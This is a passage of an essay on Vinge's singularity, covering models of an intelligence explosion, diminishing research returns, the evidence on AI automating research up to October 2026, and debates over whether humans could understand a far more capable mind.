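Chalmers acknowledged that he had no conclusive argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better ones, setting off a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the human brain limits how much anyone can learn. Machine designers may not face the same limit, because they can change the brain as well as the lessons, but a defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that this difference is enough.

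Another reason Vinge expected rapid change was that machines would run simulations faster than people can. He estimated that people, by imagining results, already solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and he thought history contradicted it. Human progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. Economic growth hardly changed during the twentieth century, even though computers became enormously faster.

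Finney answered that Vinge probably did not mean such a simple relationship. Computer simulations can be faster, larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine, and they might make little difference until they passed some threshold. The world's computers might also have been too weak in 1998 to matter compared with billions of human brains. This is a fair reply to Hanson's evidence from the twentieth century, though it meant nobody could test Vinge's claim until machines began to do a noticeable share of research.

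### A model with one unknown

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with computer speeds. Suppose computers do the research, and they take two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. The steps add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite.

The illustration assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. Suppose instead that each doubling requires *d* times as much work as the one before. Researchers still work twice as fast after every doubling, so each step takes *d*/2 times as long as the previous one. If *d* is less than 2, the steps keep getting shorter and their total length is 2/(1 − *d*/2) years, which is 4 years when *d* is 1 and 8 years when it is 1.5. If *d* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and every step takes two years, which is ordinary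 exponential growth. If *d* is greater than 2, progress slows.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (*d*) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 7.5 years | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.8 | 13 years | Infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | 20 years | Exponential |
| 2.2 | 32 years | Ever slower doublings |
| 3 | 227 years | Ever slower doublings |

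Nothing can become infinite, so the model must fail before its final date. It is still useful because it shows how much the timing depends on *d*. One person may expect a thousandfold improvement in eight years and another in two centuries only because the first thinks each step is one and a half times as hard as the last, while the second thinks it is three times as hard.

When Hanson criticised Yudkowsky's version, Yudkowsky replied that it illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He thought it too pessimistic, because it left out improvements in the quality of thought and new technologies such as molecular manufacturing. He believed that, given computing power equal to a human brain, a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could produce superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

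Sandberg described a similar dividing line in economists' models of knowledge. If knowledge grows in proportion to the existing amount, growth is exponential. If it grows in proportion to any higher power of that amount, it becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg observed that economists usually choose equations that exclude this outcome because they consider it unrealistic. Their models therefore provide less independent evidence against explosive growth than they might seem to.

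A period of accelerating growth does not show that the acceleration will continue through many more doublings. Thorstad described a well-known model from 1960, which projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had been. The model fitted the past fairly well, but people began to have fewer children, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

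Change could also feel sudden without any acceleration. Sandberg wrote equations for Yudkowsky's suggestion that machine intelligence might improve steadily from a very low starting point. People notice small differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so they would see little progress for decades and then see machines pass through the whole human range in a short time.

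### Do the problems get harder faster than the solvers improve?

Hanson thought each improvement would be harder than the last, because people make the easy ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of education add less. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily during the twentieth century without accelerating. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips did not improve faster, because the engineers' tasks had become harder too.

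Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's illustration against the past. If the pace of computer improvement depended on how much thinking all of humanity did, the pace should have increased as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depended only on the people working on hardware, doubling their number should halve the time each improvement takes, and Hanson thought nobody would expect that.

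Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argued that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves and will remain whoever does the research, though he granted that machines could master large bodies of knowledge more easily than people do.

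His most relevant example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research productivity in this field fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up the pace only by hiring far more people and spending far more money.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *d*. The period contains about 21 doublings. If the last needed eighteen times as much effort as the first, each was on average about 14 per cent harder than the one before, so *d* was about 1.14, far below 2. At that rate, Yudkowsky's sequence would end in less than five years instead of four.

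Diminishing returns of the size that Thorstad cites therefore do not by themselves prevent an explosion. The weakness of the illustration is its assumption that doubling the speed of chips doubles the speed of research. If chips twice as fast made research only 10 per cent faster, and each doubling were 14 per cent harder than the last, progress would slow down. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder.

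The historical estimate may also be too low, because the engineers of 2014 had much better computers than those of 1971. Without that help, the later doublings might have needed even more people. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered how much better computers help by imagining Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with sealed machines from 2018. He thought it wrong to expect progress to fall to its 1998 level in the first case or to become ten times faster in the second. He thought the effect would be somewhere between none and a proportional one, but admitted that he could not say where.

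Human engineers are a poor guide to what would happen after that, because a faster computer does not make them think faster. If the computer were the engineer, a faster chip would speed up all of its thinking. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, pointed out that part of this loop already existed, since designers used each generation of chips to plan the next. He could see why replacing the human designer would continue this growth, but not why it should make it explosive.

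Thorstad also objected that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Studies of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in results.

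CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, made the same point with chess alone. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line while the speed of their computers grew exponentially. The rating system is defined so that a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time.

That definition weakens the conclusion. An advantage of 100 points means odds of nearly two to one, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a 1,000-point advantage means odds of about 300 to one. When ratings rise linearly, the odds of winning therefore rise exponentially, and neither scale is the correct one. Thorstad was right to ask people who talk about a thousandfold increase in intelligence what exactly has increased, but the same question applies to anyone who says the increase has been merely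 linear.

### Waiting for the rest of the world

Even a machine that solved its own design problems quickly would depend on people and other machines. The philosopher Max More made this his main point in the 1998 debate. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost at once and whether it would transform the world within days or weeks.

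More argued that human-level machines would not necessarily improve themselves any better than people do. Humans already have human-level intelligence, yet scientists who study the mind have not made anyone much more intelligent. A fast machine could do the work of many researchers, but a research community can also divide a problem among many people. He expected speed alone to make little difference without better ideas about what intelligence is. He thought very large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

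He doubted that superintelligence would change the world so quickly, because even a fast thinker has to wait for experimental results, persuade people and institutions to cooperate, and pay for materials. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected superintelligences to join an existing economy and speed it up gradually, which he called a "Surge" rather than a Singularity.

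Hanson drew a related doubt from economic theory. If a company suddenly has faster thinkers, some of its products become cheaper to make and its output jumps. Growth then returns to its old rate unless something keeps raising the speed of thought. This shows that a single leap in intelligence is not enough for an explosion, but it does not refute the claim that each leap would cause another.

Thorstad expressed the need to wait as a mathematical objection. If one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. He listed mining materials, building factories and supplying energy as possible bottlenecks, and concluded that a single one could be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

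The simple model shows that this goes too far. Suppose that *d* is 1, but that a tenth of the first two-year step is waiting time that never gets shorter. Every doubling then takes at least about ten weeks, so infinitely many doublings can no longer fit into a finite time. But ten doublings still take only about 5.6 years, compared with 4 years without the bottleneck. If half of the first step is waiting time, every doubling takes at least a year and ten of them take 12 years. How much a bottleneck slows progress depends on how long it lasts and whether researchers can find a way round it.

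Some limits are harder to avoid. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy flows through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expected any route to better AI to meet limits of this kind sooner or later. Chalmers told another critic that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence, and that reply applies here too. Both can be right, because growth may have a ceiling far above the human level. In that case, the time taken to reach it still depends on how fast machines improve.

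### Improvement through software alone

When Vinge ranked the possibilities for the email list in September 1998, he put a very fast transition first and no Singularity second. He thought software was the most likely obstacle, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large programs. The most developed recent argument for a fast transition relies on improvements in software, since better programs do not need new factories.

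Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument in 2025 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They begin with a system that can do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to testing new models. Developers could soon run many more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. The copies would look for better training methods, data and designs to use on existing chips. Each discovery would make the next generation of AI systems better at research, but the easiest discoveries would run out.

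To judge which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson estimated *d* by comparing how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Suppose software doubles in efficiency every year while the number of researchers grows by half. Each doubling then takes one and a half times as much effort as the one before, so *d* is 1.5 and progress would accelerate once machines did the research. If the number of researchers had to double for every doubling of efficiency, *d* would be 2 and progress would only keep a steady pace. Eth and Davidson found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that progress could accelerate after full automation and that much more capable systems might follow within months.

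This argument answers several of the sceptics' points. It allows for ideas becoming harder to find; the question is whether they do so quickly enough to prevent acceleration. It also avoids the delays of building chips, but not those of running experiments, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson thought that more efficient training methods might shorten both delays, as they have in the past.

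Their evidence on this point is weaker than the model. During the years they studied, developers gained computing power as well as researchers. If the extra computing power made many of the discoveries possible, the added researchers account for less of the progress, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

Davidson and Houlden's fuller model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also includes the size of the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and the falling benefit of adding more researchers at once. That benefit falls because a thousand copies working on the same problem may repeat each other's work. An explosion could therefore begin and soon end. If software were only ten times less efficient than the best possible design, improvement would stop after little more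 than three doublings in efficiency, however quickly they came.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, considered two slower forms of feedback alongside software. AI could help engineers design better chips and help companies produce more of them. These would let growth continue after software had reached its limits, but only as fast as physical construction allowed. Progress might therefore come in a burst lasting months and then continue more slowly for years. The three describe their work as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

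### The evidence up to October 2026

By 2026, machines were doing enough research that their effect on the speed of research was a practical question. One of the clearest measurements comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of task a system can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20 per cent.

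Thorstad had challenged defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and METR's measure does. In the January figures, the task length doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The start of an explosion would look like this. In May, however, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the stricter test of an 80 per cent success rate. METR reported in the same month that its tasks were too short to give reliable results above 16 hours, a length the newest systems had already reached. The figures therefore do not show whether the doubling time is still falling.

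They also do not isolate the effect of AI helping to design better AI. Companies spent far more on chips and researchers during these years, which would have produced better systems even without that help. Task length is also an unusual unit, because a system that can do an eight-hour task is not plainly twice as intelligent as one that can do a four-hour task. Part of the difference may be that it makes fewer mistakes along the way.

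Anthropic has tried to measure the feedback more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has a commercial interest in the result, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

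Even if the figure is accurate, it implies much less acceleration than one might expect. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster. To double the speed in this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with tasks it does not lead, but it shows why the share of automated work can rise steeply for some time before the pace of research changes much. The effect would then grow quickly, reaching at most a tenfold speed-up when 90 per cent of the work is automated and a hundredfold one at 99 per cent.

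In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a joint paper on the subject. According to Exame's report, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. That would be within Vinge's window, which runs to the end of 2030.

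The results of such extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. Suppose AI systems could complete 16-hour tasks in March 2026. By the end of 2030, they could complete tasks equal to about two years of one person's work if task length doubled every seven months, or more than a century if it doubled every four months. Nobody has tested either trend on tasks nearly that long.

Vinge's date therefore remains possible, and he was right not to expect greater-than-human intelligence before 2005. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and was wrong. Machines now do work that many critics in 1998 thought very distant, and some of the feedback that Vinge described has begun. The available measurements do not show that this feedback is strong enough to cause an explosion, and a system that takes over more and more of its developers' tasks is not yet more intelligent than they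 are.

### Faster improvement and unfamiliar minds

Even if the fast view is right and machines improve a thousandfold within a decade, they would not necessarily become as different from us as we are from bacteria.

Chalmers described a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years building the atomic bomb. He thought it would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed a dog. Yet engineers might produce it without giving it any new way of thinking, by running hundreds of human-like minds about 160 million times faster than a brain. A patient physicist could follow the record of its work, since each step would be one a person might have taken.

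At that speed, a billion years of thought would take a little over six calendar years, so Yudkowsky's idea of compressing an immense future into a short time is at least arithmetically coherent. But Hanson's concession was about a billion years in which descendants would compete, spread and adapt to new places. A mind that spent a billion subjective years on mathematics might know much more mathematics and otherwise change very little. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point about hardware in 1998, when he wrote that if programmers could imitate only a small insect, a million times more computing power would give them a lot of very fast insects.

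METR's measurements have the same limitation. They compare systems with skilled people on tasks that people can do, so completing longer tasks shows more of a familiar kind of capability. A machine could reach the top of the scale either by working as a good engineer does or by using a method no engineer would recognise.

Fast improvement could still produce strange minds if machines redesigned the way they think many times and kept only the changes that made them more capable. People would have little time to examine each generation before it built the next. The strangeness of the result would depend on what the designers chose to change, and a designer in a hurry has some reason to keep the parts that already work.

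## Could humans understand a mind far more capable than their own?

Vinge made the incomprehensibility claim most boldly in an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, where he called the world after the Singularity "intrinsically unknowable" to people who live before it. People fail to understand many things because they lack time, information or a good teacher, but none of these would help them understand something intrinsically unknowable.

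Some people make it true by definition that humans could not understand a superintelligence. In July 1998, Eugene Leitl wrote on the Extropians email list that he had trouble believing in a superintelligence he could understand to a meaningful extent, because if he could understand it, either it was not a superintelligence or he was its equal. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered that they probably had different definitions. He meant a bigger and faster mind that people could understand in principle and, eventually, in detail. If we use Leitl's definition, the question becomes whether engineers could ever build a superintelligence.

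### Four things that "understand" can mean

A person can check a result without knowing how anyone found it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and showed that the product was 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number whose factors nobody had been able to find. He said the search had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone with a pencil can repeat the multiplication in a few minutes.

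*Following a derivation* means seeing that each step follows from the earlier ones. Students can often follow a long proof but still cannot explain why the theorem is true. To explain that, they have to *grasp the concepts*, which lets them summarise the argument, apply it to a new case and notice where it would fail.

*Knowing what it is like* to be the thinker is another kind of understanding. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a person could learn everything about how a bat finds its way by echoes and still not know how this feels to the bat. Bats are not more intelligent than people, so this barrier does not depend on one mind being greater than another. If we could not imagine a superintelligence's experiences, that alone would make it no harder to understand than a bat.

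A well-known puzzle shows that people can check a claim without understanding what makes it true. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend claims they differ. The man puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the friend were guessing, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man has excellent evidence that the balls differ, but he has no idea what the difference looks like. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the theory of such *zero-knowledge proofs* in the 1980s. A superintelligence could similarly convince us that something was true and teach us nothing about why.

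Vinge suggested that after the Singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success, though he accepted Nielsen's point that some clear goals are impossible for anyone. People in such a world would often know that a solution worked without knowing why. They could ask for a cure and confirm that patients recovered, but only the machines would understand how it worked.

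### Hanson on the goldfish

Hanson argued that what we know about minds suggests Vinge was wrong to treat them as points on a single line, with each creature unable to understand anything much further along. He saw this assumption in Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish.

1. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones.
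2. Our ancestors became general when they acquired language, perhaps because life in large tribes required them to keep track of who thought what about whom.
3. Other animals have impressive skills, but they can hardly abstract from their experiences or tell each other about them.
4. Whether one mind can understand another therefore depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds in general.

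On this argument, a goldfish fails to understand because it is below the threshold, and humans are above it. A superintelligence would be further above it, but Hanson saw no reason why it could not explain itself to us. He allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed, but he expected people to learn them, just as they had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

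Hanson supported this with a less convincing example. He wrote that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as statements in logic. CYC could store a statement about grief and derive others from it, but few people would say that it understood grief. Expressing a claim is much easier than grasping it, and Hanson's first step concerns expression.

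In an earlier email, *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) described what the opposite view would require. The sciences of mind have many concepts for classifying the minds of people, animals and machines. We can use them to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds and work out which ones somebody might want to build. Anyone who believes in incomprehensible gods must think that the world will start producing creatures from outside this zoo before it has produced many of those inside, and that the outsiders will be the important ones. Hanson mentioned older researchers' complaint that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. That might mean people have already found most of the important concepts, or that human minds keep returning to the few they can reach.

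Hanson admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him, and concluded that, given enough people and time, we could understand "just about anything important". A single person can handle only so much complexity, but he thought humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. In one of the messages collected by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan gave the examples of a Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel, which he had heard no one person could fully understand.

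One gap in the argument is that there may be further thresholds beyond the one already crossed. Sullivan answered this, at least for computation, using programming languages described by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In BlooP, every loop must have a limit fixed in advance, so the language cannot compute many computable functions. FlooP allows loops without a limit and can compute everything that any known computer can. Hofstadter also named a still more powerful language, GlooP, but nobody has been able to devise it. Sullivan thought that believing in a mind we were intrinsically unable to understand was like believing in GlooP. He conceded that he might not be able to prove the belief inconsistent, and called it only slightly incoherent.

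### What Vinge answered

Vinge took Hanson's main point to be that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He had no decisive argument against this, only some considerations. He apologised that several of them rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially that they would resemble distributed systems, in which many linked computers share a task. Hanson's answer, *Singularity*, quotes Vinge's suggestion that higher technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours.

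Hanson readily granted this, and it does little to weaken his case, because a style of cognition may be foreign to us without being hard to describe. Distributed computing is an example. No human thinks by dividing herself among a thousand machines that sometimes fail, yet students learn how such systems work and engineers repair them.

In his reply, Vinge weakens his own position by describing a superhuman that resembles a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He borrowed the framework from Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent by itself. The superhuman's inner society would be vastly more complicated than ours, and an agent at the top, perhaps no deeper than a person, would make decisions based on what the agents below it produced. Vinge was amused that people often cite creativity, which also works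 below awareness, as proof that they differ from machines.

Sullivan noticed that large companies already work this way. A chief executive with an ordinary human mind makes decisions using information that thousands of people and their computers have gathered and digested.

If superhumans were like this, they might not understand themselves either. A chess master often knows that a move is right before she can say why, and the agent at the top of Vinge's creature would have the same problem on a far larger scale. It could not tell people its reasons, even if they were able to understand them.

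Vinge also expected people to stop understanding their machines for a reason unrelated to superintelligence. In his reply to More, he suggested watching how programmers build large systems. He thought the systems would probably become too complex for them if they kept to traditional engineering. But if they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Some might worry about using such systems where lives were at stake, and he answered, mentioning Lassie, that people had relied on animals before.

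This was a good forecast. Around 2012, neural networks overtook other methods of recognising images, and most leading AI systems since then have been networks that developers train instead of writing line by line. Such a network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Developers stopped understanding how their systems worked while those systems were still far less capable than people, so the difficulty of understanding them comes at least partly from how engineers build them.

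### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch has defended a stronger version of Hanson's view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he called humans *universal explainers*, meaning they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument begins with a principle of physics he proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. A superintelligence would be a physical system, so a universal computer could do all its thinking, given enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper can also carry out any computation by hand.

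Deutsch holds that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that no mind could have a more powerful method. A superintelligence could be faster and have a better memory, but people can improve their own speed and memory with technology.

Deutsch thinks the human mind made a jump to universality similar to one in the history of numerals. Roman numerals require new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their positions can represent any whole number. A modest change in the rules produced that universality, and there is no further jump beyond it.

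He also argued that believing in a realm beyond human explanation is much like believing in magic. If such a realm affected the things we do explain, he reasoned, our explanations of them would fail too. This doesn't necessarily follow, because one part of the world can be largely independent of another. For example, sailors could predict tides long before anyone knew what atoms were made of.

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't, so he saw no reason to think that humans can grasp everything.

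McGinn believed that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argued that some property of the brain must explain it, but that we have no way to form a concept of that property. Introspection gives us concepts only of consciousness, and examining the brain gives us concepts only of its cells and chemistry, so neither can reveal what links them. He thought the link was perfectly natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

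The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that animals are a poor comparison, because monkeys cannot even understand a question about electrons. McGinn needs an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer, and no animal is one. Humans can ask how brains produce consciousness, so they may be in a much better position than monkeys. But being able to understand a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. A child can understand Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, while Andrew Wiles's proof takes a trained mathematician years to absorb.

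David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was more interested in questions we cannot ask. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), he observed that a single-celled paramecium cannot wonder about the things it does not know, and asked whether we might be in the same position. He stressed the limits of human language, which people usually praise for its power. Mathematics, on which science depends, consists of finite strings of symbols, much like human sentences. Wolpert found it suspicious that a form of expression suited to communication between apes should also be suited to describing all of reality. Perhaps our mathematics captures only the part of reality that such strings can express.

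Nobody could give an example of something that finite strings of symbols cannot express, because describing it would show that it was within our reach. The suspicion that such things exist also gives little support to the claim that humans could not understand a superintelligence. Digital computers, which people designed with human mathematics, store and transform finite strings of symbols too, so a superintelligence running on one may well be unable to express those things either.

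Rees has suggested that a unified theory of physics or a full explanation of consciousness might be beyond human brains, just as Einstein's ideas are beyond a chimpanzee. In a 2017 Aeon essay, he replied to Deutsch that being able to compute something is not the same as comprehending it. His example was the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape. A point *c* belongs to the set if the numbers never grow without limit when we start at zero and repeatedly square the current number and add *c*. The rule fits on one line, but no human who knew only the rule could picture the shape as she can picture a circle.

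The example supports Rees's distinction between computing and insight. It also slightly supports Deutsch's view, because a cheap computer can draw the shape, and people who have seen the drawing can explore the shape and prove theorems about it.

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that people often confuse two limits. We may be unable to represent some truth at all, or we may be able to state and use it but never find it intuitive. Quantum mechanics is an example of the second. Physicists use it to predict experimental results to many decimal places, although nobody can picture what it describes. If understanding requires a picture, then humans already don't understand some of the physics they discovered, and a superintelligence's ideas might be incomprehensible in the same way.

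### From "computable" to "understandable"

Deutsch and Sullivan both infer what people could understand from what they could compute. Sullivan argued that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," provided we do not run out of memory.

Time is at least as great a problem. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce the same output. She would then know the word, but doing the arithmetic would not have shown her why the model produced it. Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment describes a similar case, in which a man follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols that he cannot read. People disagree about whether the whole system understands Chinese, but they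 generally agree that the man doesn't.

Universal computation is also common. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that this system can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Nobody concludes from this that a row of coloured cells could understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike Rule 110, also create explanations. That is true, but his argument then depends entirely on the step about explanation, and no theorem supports that step the way the theory of computation supports the step about computing.

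The science-fiction writer Greg Egan has said that a person could work through anything "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". Some problems might require billions of years and a notebook the size of the Milky Way. In the 1998 debate, Nielsen gave an example from computer science, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. It can always be solved by computing for long enough, but researchers have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve it efficiently. Even fairly modest cases are therefore hopeless in practice, for a superintelligence as well as for humans.

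Even if people manage to understand something about a far more capable mind, they may do so too late to use it. Sullivan compared their position to that of an 8086, a processor from the 1970s, trying to break codes that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The 8086 might succeed in breaking Monday's code, but only years later, when it would be of no use.

Suppose a machine produces a proof of 10 million lines and a mathematician needs 10 seconds to check each line. Checking the whole proof would take one reader about 27,800 hours, or about 14 years at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred readers who shared it equally would finish in about seven weeks, but each would have read only one per cent of it.

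The division of labour can go much further. A proof of 10 trillion lines would take one reader 14 million years to check. If all 8 billion people on Earth took an equal share, each would have 1,250 lines and could finish in three and a half hours. Together they would have checked every step, but quite possibly nobody would know why the theorem was true. Hanson is therefore right that groups escape the limits of their members when they check results or follow derivations, but to grasp the concepts, somebody has to see how the parts fit together.

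Good concepts make arguments shorter. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 steps. A child who notices that 1 + 1,000, 2 + 999 and so on all make 1,001 can multiply that by the 500 pairs to get 500,500, and can use the same method on similar lists. A superintelligence that wanted to explain a proof of 10 million lines might likewise find an idea that reduced it to 50 pages.

Such an idea may not exist. If a formula could use the length of a mathematical statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could try every possible proof up to that limit and settle whether the statement was provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle this for every statement, so no such formula exists. Some short theorems must therefore have enormously long shortest proofs. A fast machine could get through some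 proofs that no person could, but others would be too long even for the machine.

Human memory limits the concepts people can grasp as well as the proofs they can follow. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience of interpreting data to explain graphs in which several variables affected one another. Participants had difficulty with four interacting variables and did no better than chance with five. People usually get round such limits by treating several things as one, as a driver thinks of "traffic" rather than forty separate cars. This works only if grouping the parts doesn't lose important information. A machine might easily understand an idea that required considering twenty things at once, without grouping them, that humans would always find difficult, although nobody has yet produced an example.

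In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. Suppose a program refuses a loan after weighing 500 facts about the applicant. The explanation "Your income is too low" is easy to understand but leaves out the other 499 facts. A list of all 500 with their weights would be accurate, but no applicant could take it in.

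Yampolskiy's conclusion follows largely from his demand for complete accuracy. By that standard, nobody can explain why they took a new job, because a complete answer would include the state of billions of neurons. All explanations leave things out, and they are still good if the missing details would not change what the listener needs to know. The loan program would be incomprehensible in a more troubling sense if nobody could use a short summary of it to predict its decisions even approximately.

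Researchers have fully worked out a few methods that machines learned without being taught them by people. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small neural network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 makes 37. The network turned each number into angles around a circle and combined them using trigonometric formulas taught in school. Hardly anyone would add this way, but people who know the formulas can follow it. Large systems are much harder to understand. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its tools for tracing such steps in one of its language models gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

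### Lessons from chess and Go

Machines have been better than every human at chess for about two decades and at Go for about a decade, so both games are a small test of whether people can learn from a more capable player.

In a 2025 PNAS paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported the most direct experiment on this question. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it selected from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero played better after training on examples of it.

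Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new positions. Nobody gave them names or definitions, so they had to infer each concept from examples. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Only four grandmasters took part, and each attempted 12 to 16 puzzles in a round, so one more correct answer raised a score by 6 to 8 percentage points. The smallest gain was a single puzzle. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from growing used to the task. The researchers had also discarded every concept that a weaker program could not learn. That made sense for teaching chess players, but it means the results don't show whether AlphaZero also has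 concepts that nobody could teach.

The evidence from Go covers many more people and is less direct. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Players also made more moves that had never appeared in the same situation in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be good.

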